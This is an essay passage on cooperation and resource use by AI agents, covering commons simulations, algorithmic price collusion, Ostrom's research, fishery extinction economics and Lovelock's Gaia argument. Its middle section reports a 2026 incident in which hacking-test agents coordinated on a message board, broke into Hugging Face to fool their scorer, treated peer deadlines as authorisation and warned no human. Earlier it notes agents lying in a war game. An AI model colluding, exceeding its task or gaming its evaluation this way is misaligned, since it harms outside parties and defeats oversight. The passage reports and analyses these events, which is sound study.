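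Five runs per condition is a small sample, and for several models all five were identical, so they give little more information than one run would. The peasants also can't resist the king by mocking him, leaving or banding together, as Boehm's foragers did, and they have nothing to withhold. The experiment therefore tests what a powerful agent does when its only reason for restraint is its own future harvest. GPT-5 failed as king where the older GPT-4o succeeded, which is evidence against the idea that newer models will always show restraint for that reason.

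### Agents that write their own laws

The economist Elinor Ostrom found that real communities can look after shared resources by making their own rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let LLM agents try to do the same. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish and talk as before, but each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

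After fishing, the agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, penalise offenders, move savings between agents or expel an agent. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters its immediate effects, and a law that wins a majority stays in force. This process is much like Hardin's mutually agreed coercion.

Rehm did 40 runs per condition, five with each of eight models. When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, the group got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% with them. This gain of 22.5 percentage points is encouraging but uncertain. It would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.035), but Rehm made six, and correcting for that raises p to 0.21.

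Groups with laws lost their advantage when the lake could no longer feed everyone. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 units and its yield to 28. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and no group without laws did. In an intermediate version, where the lake yields just enough on average, 5% of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws.

A yield of 28 units feeds four agents, so a group of five could save four by expelling one. Rehm counts this as a success as long as nobody starves. The agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, only 1.6% of the proposals that would visibly and immediately expel a particular agent became law.

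To find out why, Rehm took one expulsion law and changed only when it would take effect and what a preview showed voters. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% when it named Qwen's own agent.

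Three changes to the harshest version had different effects:

| Change | Runs without starvation | How the successful groups managed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | – |
| Shared treasury of 100 units | 11 of 40 | Ten of the eleven kept all five members |
| Longer reasoning before proposals and votes | 11 of 40 | All eleven removed members |
| One agent can pass laws without a vote | 6 of 40 | The ruler passed every expulsion law |

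The treasury's success makes sense because five agents on a lake that yields 28 units are 7 units short each round, and 100 units would cover that shortfall for 14 rounds, though the agents still had to pass a law to share them out. Agents that reasoned for longer achieved the same success rate by sacrificing members, so a survival rate alone doesn't show how well a group treated its weakest members. The result for the single ruler falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

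### Impatience when supplies run short

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar threshold in groups without laws or communication. Four copies of a model each manage an electricity supply that has a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each can store energy in a private battery, add to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve or use less energy. The reserve refills by itself, fastest when it is at a medium level. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own supply running, and they don't mention protecting the reserve.

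Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when demand was no higher than the maximum refill rate. All three overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate. At 20%, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, and by round seven the reserve had fallen to a level at which it refilled more slowly, which left the agents with less energy for themselves.

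Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. The models behaved more like agents with a higher discount rate, who care much less about later rounds.

Another possible explanation, besides impatience, is that the agents expected their neighbours to drain the reserve, which would give them little reason to save any. They couldn't see how much the others had drawn. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that earlier commons experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error how much to harvest, also found that the outcome depends on how the agents interact.

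### Friendly and hostile groups

A few words about how agents relate to one another can also change how a group manages its lake. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to GovSim about how favourably agents regard one another, how much they trust one another or how they respond to one another's proposals. Groups of three with entirely positive relations did clearly better than those with entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation type.

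But friendly statements did not reliably improve on saying nothing. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B did better in some arrangements and worse in others. Results also depended on the shape of the network. Shen and colleagues stated a relation between every pair of agents in some groups, and between only some pairs in others, which were arranged as chains, stars or trees. All the agents could still talk to one another, so these results don't show what happens when some agents can't communicate.

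When Shen and colleagues had models debate factual questions, describing all the relations between agents as friendly usually made the final answers less accurate than describing no relations, because the agents sometimes agreed more readily on wrong answers. A friendly group could presumably also agree on too high a catch if its members misjudged the stock.

The way the problem is described also affects the results. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up unless the residents remove it, and kept the mathematics equivalent. Eight models that had ruined the lake also played this version, and five of them kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. Some groups discussed taking turns, as flatmates do, which never happened in the fishery. A model's success with one resource therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would manage another.

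Agents can also protect a shared resource while fighting each other. In a war game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and all of them lose if it runs out. Agents that could see their neighbours' strength attacked more often but preserved more of the biosphere. Announcing attacks in advance lowered the risk of extinction without stopping the fighting. Agents sometimes lied in these announcements, even when they had no permission to lie.

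### Where the experiments disagree

The studies differ on how much communication matters. GovSim's groups did worse when they couldn't talk, but the groups of equals in Borah's study nearly always succeeded without talking, as did the energy groups when there was enough for everyone. Rehm's agents talked and voted but still failed when the resource was scarce. One explanation that fits all four studies is that talking helps agents agree on a limit that leaves everyone with enough, but is less necessary when the rules or plentiful supplies make restraint easy, and often fails when some agents must go without enough.

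They also seem to disagree about hierarchy, perhaps because their rulers had different powers. Borah's kings, who could take the resource itself, usually destroyed the pool. Groups under Rehm's single ruler did no worse than groups that voted. That ruler could pass only laws that the software had checked, and each agent still chose its own catch within the rules. Together with the success of many capped bosses, this suggests that unlimited access to the resource does more harm than rank. The six runs that succeeded under Rehm's ruler are too few to show that giving one agent control over the laws helps.

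### Fish as a harvest

These experiments are only indirect evidence for the ecosystem claim, because the living things in them matter only as a resource for the agents. In GovSim, a lake that the agents fish down to 50 tons every month is as good as one that nobody has touched, since both are full at the start of the next month. The simulated lake has no other species, and fishing does not damage the lakebed. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim in which the agents can't talk, measures a run by how long the resource lasts and how much the agents take from it.

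GovSim gives a group a lower efficiency score when it leaves fish that it could have caught sustainably. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o agents never took more than the lake could replace, but they scored 59% because they caught only that share of the sustainable catch. Agents that left fish in the water for the sake of the fish, or for the herons, would also be scored as inefficient.

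Success in these games is therefore evidence of prudent use, which falls well short of stewardship. For example, GPT-4o's kings stripped most of the pool in the final month of Borah's game, when there were no more harvests to come. A steward would have had as much reason to spare it then as in the month before.

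## Cooperation among AI agents in real use

When AI systems cooperate in real markets and on real computer networks, they can harm people who have no part in the cooperation, whereas a lake running dry in the simulations harmed nobody outside them. It therefore matters who cooperates with whom and who is harmed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the work, *New Report*, briefly defines them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as when two delivery robots meet in a corridor and keep dodging to the same side. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, for example in markets.

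### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Economists have studied collusion most closely in pricing software. Trivedi and colleagues note that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. This finding goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a simulation study that Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020.

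In the simulation, two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its price to a simple learning program. Every round, the program picks one of 15 prices based on what both firms charged in the previous round. For each pair of past prices, it keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each choice. After each round, it updates its estimate using the profit it just made and the profit it predicts for later rounds. It chooses almost at random at first and gradually experiments less. The programs can't exchange messages, and nobody tells them to collude.

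Their profits nevertheless ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it, much as a generous tit-for-tat player would.

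The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why this works, if a high price counts as cooperation and a low one as defection. A firm that undercuts its rival gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in each round of the price war that follows. The programs valued profit in the next round at 95% of profit now, so a one-round war would take away only 1.9, which is less than the firm gained. A two-round war would take away about 3.7, making undercutting a net loss. Both firms benefit from keeping prices high, but the payoffs leave out the customers who pay those prices.

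The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years, although a firm could train its program in a simulation first. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much lower when programs also calculated what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose. Language models don't need the long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents running on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected the price.

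The best-known field evidence comes from German filling stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a jump in the number of price changes per day. In places with two competing stations, profit margins stayed the same when only one station seemed to have adopted the software. When both seemed to have adopted it, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about 2 cents to the price drivers pay per litre. The rise began roughly a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. But the researchers had to infer adoption and could not see inside the software, so the evidence is good but circumstantial.

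Competition law is hard to apply to this kind of collusion because American law forbids companies to agree on prices but lets a company charge a high price it chose by itself. The best-known American case concerns something closer to an ordinary agreement. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them avoid competing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but accepted limits on its use of such data. The landlords shared a supplier, so the case doesn't show that separate programs learn to collude, and the settlement wouldn't stop programs that did.

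Evans and colleagues expect advanced AI to be social, but they also warn that financial regulators using spreadsheets will be no match for collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a far larger group of AI agents cooperated at the expense of an outsider. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back a code, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave each other messages on a system they all used to install software.

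OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of these were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

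Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to fool the program that scored their test, and hoped that Hugging Face's data would reveal how it worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents wanted the answers to the test, and in August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still named looking up solutions as a primary driver. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

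These counts are rough because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

On either account, the agents were not seeking power over Hugging Face. An employee of the company told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They still did harm. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also took over a program belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and later broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The agents gained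 nothing from the breach, since OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag and they could have passed without touching Hugging Face.

### How the agents organised themselves

Leaders emerged within a day. The agent that started the main board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer set up several lines of research and began handing out work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face, and the newcomer's share of assignments fell to about 5%.

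This was a loose hierarchy that lasted only days. The leaders had no way to punish an agent that ignored them, so their position depended on the others' willingness to follow. The first leader still applied pressure by appointing recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. Several did, and their runs crashed or ended while the group learned from the result.

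Such sacrifices meet the definition of cooperation, but the agents often gave up little. Many volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen the flag in a way the scorer would not accept. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. But an agent that believed it could still pass removed one of the riskier experiments, which it had invented itself, minutes before submitting its work because it decided the risk to its own score was too great.

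Reciprocity explains little of the sharing. Explicit trades were rare, and some agents passed on their findings just as their own runs were ending, too late for anyone to return the favour. Most of the agents were copies of the same model, which fits the theory that copies have a special reason to cooperate, but the investigators didn't test this. OpenAI offers a simpler explanation. It trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the habit spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

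The agents also invented rules. An agent could claim a shared job, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown and took over after nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Another group kept blocking a shared queue despite requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written what.

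In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the blocked queue was miscoordination and the attack as a whole was collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a true failure, which shared standards can reduce, and collusion as something agents do because it serves their ends. At Hugging Face, the agents wrote some of those standards themselves. Each one that worked made them better at cheating together, and so more dangerous to the companies they broke into.

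### Agents that held back

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them can have refused. Many were active only before it began or after it died down. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

Many of the agents that joined the attack had recognised that it went beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". In an example from OpenAI, an agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

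A few agents stayed out of the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that saw it as malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and withdrew. Some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected only to particular methods. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset from the system they had taken over, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

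None of them warned a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board, which the attackers were also using.

This counts against the hope that AIs would police one another on people's behalf, as in Hendrycks's alliance against selfish AIs. The agents did enforce some limits, but almost entirely within their own group. To protect Hugging Face, an agent would have had to side with an outsider against its peers. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That might make refusals more common, but distrust alone wouldn't lead an agent to raise the alarm.

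### How far a few incidents go as evidence

The attack shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to, and harm third parties in the process, but it doesn't show how often they would. Only a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched used the board. The 90% figure describes agents that had already spent hours there, most of them stuck on tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved.

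The agents were also running without many of the usual safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the conditions under which a model runs greatly affect its behavior.

The message board was one of several. OpenAI's models left notes for one another in May, and after a repair in early July wiped the old board, new ones appeared within days. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have made similar boards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents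 of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, though some may not have involved agents working together.

The public knows about such cases largely because companies choose to reveal them. As Platformer points out, nobody required OpenAI to publish this much detail, so there may be other cases that companies haven't disclosed. The record also leaves out cooperation that goes well. When ten agents divide up a programming job and finish it without trouble, their user has no reason to investigate. A list of incidents will therefore make cooperation among AIs look more harmful than it usually is. Estimating how often such cooperation hurts outsiders would also require records of ordinary encounters between agents, including those in which they could have gained at someone else's expense but didn't.

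## When the best plan for an owner destroys a living resource

Hugging Face could go to law enforcement when AI agents cooperated against it. A fish stock can't, so its fate depends on what its users want from it and how they deal with one another. Many users may each take too much, although all would be better off if everyone held back, as on Hardin's pasture. Or a single owner, with no rivals and a perfect forecast, may find that using up the stock is the most profitable plan. Cooperation can solve the first problem but not the second, because the single owner's plan already gives it what it wants.

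### Communities that prevent overuse

In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom points out that investigators deliberately keep the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma apart. People who share a pasture or a fishery can talk to one another and change the rules. To find out how often they do, she and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources. The few that recorded the users, their behaviour, their rules and the condition of the resource covered 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

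Of the 44 fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 (72%) performed well. The 12 run by governments seem to have done worse, but the lecture gives conflicting figures for them, 40% and seven systems (which would be 58%). We can't infer from these rates how often communities succeed in general, since researchers may prefer to write about arrangements that have lasted. But the successes do show that users aren't always trapped.

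Ostrom hoped to identify the particular rules that made communities succeed, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take. She looked instead for broader features that lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. The main ones are these:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
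- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, check what people take and how the resource is doing.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.

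In a later review of more than 100 studies that tested these conditions, two thirds of the studies supported them. None of the communities in the original research punished a single offence with permanent defection, which is the unforgiving player's strategy in the repeated game. That makes sense on a pasture, where villagers who overgrazed for ever in revenge would ruin their own grass. Ostrom also found that the gloomy predictions are well supported where users don't know one another and can't communicate.

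The Swiss village of Törbel faced the same problem as Hardin's herdsmen. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village in the 1970s, and Ostrom later discussed it in *Governing the Commons*. Families owned their own fields but shared the high pastures where their cows spent the summer. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send up more cows than they could feed through the winter. A family with hay for three cows therefore couldn't buy ten in spring, fatten them on the shared grass and sell them in autumn. Only citizens had grazing rights, and the citizens voted on the village statutes. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce the rule.

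The arrangement was still working more than 450 years after the rule was written. But every family in Törbel wanted the pasture to last, and the official could fine any of them. Cooperation got each family to do its part in a plan they all preferred.

### One owner and no rivals

The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that a rational owner of a fishery could do best by wiping out the stock. Economists had thought that private ownership would reliably protect a fishery. In 1962, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner had argued that a sole owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount Clark's challenge to this view in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*.

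The simplest version of his argument assumes that the price of fish never changes and that catching them costs nothing. Suppose a lake can support at most 1,000 tons of fish. This limit is its carrying capacity, K. When fish are scarce, each has plenty of food and the stock grows at nearly its full rate, r. As the lake fills up, growth slows, and it stops at 1,000 tons. In the logistic model, the standard description of this pattern, a stock of x tons grows each year by

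r × x × (1 − x/K).

If r is 10%, a stock of 100 tons grows by 9 tons a year, a stock of 500 tons by 25, and a stock of 900 tons by 9. Growth peaks at half of capacity, so the owner can take at most 25 tons a year indefinitely.

To decide whether to catch one more ton, the owner needs to know what that ton would add to yearly growth if it stayed in the water. It would breed, but it would also leave less food for the rest. On balance it adds

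r × (1 − 2x/K).

An extra ton of stock adds 0.08 tons of growth a year when the stock is 100 tons and nothing when it is 500. Above 500 tons, an extra ton reduces growth.

The owner could instead sell the ton and invest the money. Call the yearly return δ, which is also the owner's discount rate. Diekert (2013), in *Optimal management of renewable resources*, explains that at the best stock the owner is indifferent between banking the value of a fish and leaving it to grow. While the money would earn more, the owner should keep fishing the stock down. The price of fish drops out, because it affects both options equally. The two returns are equal when r × (1 − 2x/K) = δ, which gives a best stock of

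x = (K/2) × (1 − δ/r).

The owner therefore keeps a stock equal to half the carrying capacity times (1 − discount rate / growth rate). With 10% growth and a 4% discount rate, that is 30% of capacity. With 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, the formula gives a negative number. Even the last few fish, with plenty of food, grow in number by only 3% a year while money earns 5%, so the most profitable plan is extinction. *Notes on Fisheries Economics* (Lozada, 2019) sets the stock to zero whenever the discount rate is above the growth rate.

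The table shows the owner's annual income, in tons' worth of fish, under three plans. The owner starts with a full lake, catches the surplus at once, invests the proceeds and then catches only each year's growth.

| Stock the owner keeps | 10% growth, 4% discount rate | 3% growth, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tons | 45 | 32.5 |
| 300 tons | 49 | 41.3 |
| None | 40 | 50 |

This result doesn't depend on rivalry. If ten families shared the lake in the right-hand column and cooperated perfectly, they would act as one owner, agree to empty it and divide the money fairly. Greater intelligence wouldn't save the fish either, since the owner in the model already foresees everything. A species might survive because nobody finds it worth catching. But intelligent users who cooperate have a reason to protect it only if its survival is one of their aims or helps them achieve another.

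Many commercial fish breed too fast for destroying the stock to be an owner's best plan. *Optimal harvesting under annuity and compound interest laws* (Sau, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives growth rates above 60% a year for jack mackerel and typically below 30% for Atlantic cod and other slow-growing stocks. At 30% growth and a 5% discount rate, the owner would keep the stock at about 42% of carrying capacity. The danger is greater for whales, elephants and other animals that bear a single calf every few years.

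### When the last fish is expensive to catch

Real fishing costs money, and it usually costs more per fish as the stock thins out and boats have to search longer. Suppose fish sell for 1 a ton and catching a ton costs 100 divided by the number of tons in the lake. Catching a ton costs 0.1 when the lake is full and 1 when 100 tons are left, so the owner never fishes the stock below 100 tons. With 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, the most profitable stock is now about 180 tons instead of none.

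Sinn (1982) stresses that extinction can be the best plan only if fish sell for more than they cost to catch even when hardly any remain. Where they do, Clark's stricter condition, a discount rate more than twice the growth rate r, makes extinction certain to be optimal. A fish left in the water benefits the owner by breeding and by making the others cheaper to catch. Each benefit yields an annual return of at most r on the fish's value, so a discount rate above 2r outweighs both together. For the stock that grows at 3%, Clark's condition requires a discount rate above 6%.

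This protection is weak for fish that swim in schools. As their numbers fall, they occupy a smaller area but stay just as densely packed, so a boat that finds the school fills its nets as easily as before. *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (2014) makes a similar point about any species whose range shrinks as it declines.

Economists disagree about how often the danger arises in practice. In *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton used evidence from real fisheries to argue that owners would do best to keep more fish than the stock that gives the largest lasting catch, and that even a high discount rate posed no threat of extinction. Clark and his colleagues replied that this depends on how catches respond to effort and stock size. In the model under dispute, the result depends on the sum of two percentages: the rise in catch from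 1% more effort and the rise from 1% more fish. If the sum is above 1, extinction is never the best plan. If it is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the best plan. For one of the fisheries in the 2007 article, the sum was exactly 1. In 2015 Munro and Sumaila, who admire Clark's work and have written with him, described the debate as ongoing.

The starting size of the stock can matter more than the discount rate. Some species can't recover once they fall below a minimum number, for example because the survivors can't find mates. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proved that if a stock is only just above that minimum, and some fishing below it is profitable, the owner gains more by fishing the stock to extinction than by waiting for it to grow. This holds at any discount rate, because recovery would take so long.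 In Cropper's model, a large stock may be safe even when the discount rate is high.

### Valuing the living stock

The owner's plan also changes if living fish are worth something to the owner. If each living ton gives the owner a yearly benefit equal to a certain percentage of its sale price, that percentage is added to what the fish earn by breeding. The results for the lake with 3% growth and a 5% discount rate are as follows.

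| Yearly value of a living ton, as a share of its price | Best stock to keep |
|---|---|
| 2% or less | None |
| 4% | 333 tons |
| 5% | 500 tons |
| 8% or more | 1,000 tons (no fishing) |

A small concern for the fish may therefore make no difference, while a somewhat larger one can save most of them. Existence value is economists' term for the value people place on a species' survival even if they never see or use the species. Munro and Sumaila expect private owners to give it very little weight, because everyone who cares about the species benefits whether or not they pay. A government might count it in full, but an AI that owned the lake would count it only if its objective included the fish or the wishes of people who cared about them.

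### Uncertainty and patience

Uncertainty does not reliably protect the resource. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) finds that larger random swings in a population raise the level at which the owner should start harvesting. But *Harvesting a Renewable Resource under Uncertainty* (Saphores, 2003) finds that the stock level at which it is best to harvest can rise or fall as uncertainty increases.

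Uncertain ownership makes matters worse, because a yearly chance of losing the lake works roughly like a higher discount rate, provided that the owner's money is safe. With 10% growth and a 4% discount rate, the owner keeps 300 tons. If there is also a 6% yearly chance that somebody else will take the lake, the effective rate is 10% and the owner keeps none. An AI that cared only about what it could achieve before being switched off might be similarly impatient.

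An AI that expected to last for centuries might have a very low discount rate, although the AI models that shared an energy reserve behaved as if theirs were high. In the lake with 3% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the stock that is best for the owner from zero to a third of capacity. At a discount rate of zero, the best stock is half of capacity whatever the growth rate. In this simple model, the owner then never wipes out the fish, but still removes half of them from a full lake.

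Patience may not be enough to lower δ, because δ is also the return on the owner's other investments. An AI might care about the year 3000 as much as the present and still sell fish that grow by 3% a year to build data centres that earn 20%. If it expected such returns to fall one day, it might keep some fish to breed from later, but a few tanks would be enough for that, so it would not need to preserve the lake.

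### Replacing the ecosystem

Owners can also destroy a species without harvesting it or wanting it gone. In *Aspects of Species Extinction*, Fisher (1987) treats habitat loss as a bigger threat than overharvesting. Along the Amu Darya in Central Asia, for example, farmers who take water for crops leave less for the fish downstream. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) use this river as the setting for a simulation in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*.

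In such cases patience can make the outcome worse. Suppose a forest earns its owner 100 a year from timber and fruit, and a plantation on the same land would earn 300. Clearing and planting would cost 2,000. To an impatient owner with a 15% discount rate, an extra 200 a year forever is worth about 1,333 today, so the owner leaves the forest alone. To a patient owner with a 2% discount rate, it is worth 10,000, so the owner clears the forest and the animals that lived there lose their home.

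Foresters in Prussia and Saxony did something like this from the late eighteenth century, as James C. Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). They wanted a steady yield of wood, so they learned to measure the timber in a forest precisely. They then replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged Norway spruce and cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood. Their accounts left out most of what they removed, including the plants that villagers used for food, fodder and medicine.

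The first spruce grew very well, partly because they fed on soil the old forest had built up. Trees take about 80 years to mature, so the trouble became clear only after the second planting, roughly a century after the work began. Scott cites an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce lowered production by 20 to 30%. Storms and pests also did more damage in the uniform stands. Foresters later put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed, and brought back ants and spiders.

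These foresters were skilled, well organised and willing to wait decades for a harvest, but they were wrong about what spruce needed. Better science would have corrected that mistake. But a forester who understood the soil perfectly and still valued only timber would have kept the fungi that feed spruce roots and had no reason to keep a wild flower that did nothing for the trees. The same narrow focus has hurt fisheries. *Current Problems in the Management of Marine Fisheries*, by Beddington, Agnew and Clark, lists neglect of the effects of fishing on ecosystems among the widely accepted failures of fisheries management.

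## Arguments that advanced AI would preserve nature, and the replies

An AI might have reasons to protect a forest besides the value of its timber. It might need living things, learn from them, care about them as some people do, or find that leaving them alone takes too few resources to make destroying them worthwhile.

These reasons would matter even if AI had already displaced people. Forests could grow back over empty cities after a nuclear war, but after an AI takeover the AI would still be there, and its solar panels would compete with the trees for sunlight.

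### Whether AI would need a living planet

The scientist James Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, argues that intelligent machines will protect living things because the machines will need them to keep Earth cool. In the 1970s Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. The Sun now gives off 20% more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, that is enough to raise Earth's surface to 50°C, but living things help send the excess back into space.

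In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, the journalist Bryan Appleyard describes Daisyworld, a simulation that shows how living things could regulate a planet's temperature without anyone planning it. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white ones reflect it and have a cooling effect. When the star grows hotter, white daisies spread and bring the temperature back down. On Earth, plants take carbon dioxide out of the air, and trees cool themselves by evaporating water. In another profile by Appleyard, Lovelock gives the example of a conifer staying cooler than a slate roof on a hot day.

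Some biologists rejected the Gaia hypothesis. Stephen Jay Gould called it a metaphor, and Richard Dawkins said it conflicted with Darwinian evolution. But the argument about AI can hold even if these critics are right, because it requires only that living things cool the planet, not that they form a single system.

The weaker premise is that machines could not cool the planet themselves. White sheets would cool Daisyworld as well as white daisies do. Daisies spread by themselves when the planet warms, but an AI with enough sheets could monitor the temperature and lay out more when needed. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock himself expects the machines to use other kinds of geoengineering. Each method that worked would reduce the machines' need for plants.

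Cooling the planet might not require many species, either. The Daisyworld model stays stable with two. The real Earth is far more complicated, but an AI that wanted only a cool planet could keep the plankton and fast-growing trees that cool it best and let other species, such as tigers, die out.

Lovelock also thinks AI will be about as vulnerable to heat as people are. Even if that were true of the first machines, engineers could redesign later ones for a hotter planet or move them somewhere cooler. Nobody can do this for most fish. When NASA asked Lovelock to help look for life on Mars, he concluded from the planet's stable atmosphere that there was none. NASA later landed two spacecraft there, so machines can evidently operate on a planet that no living thing regulates, although Mars is cold and so doesn't show that they could withstand heat.

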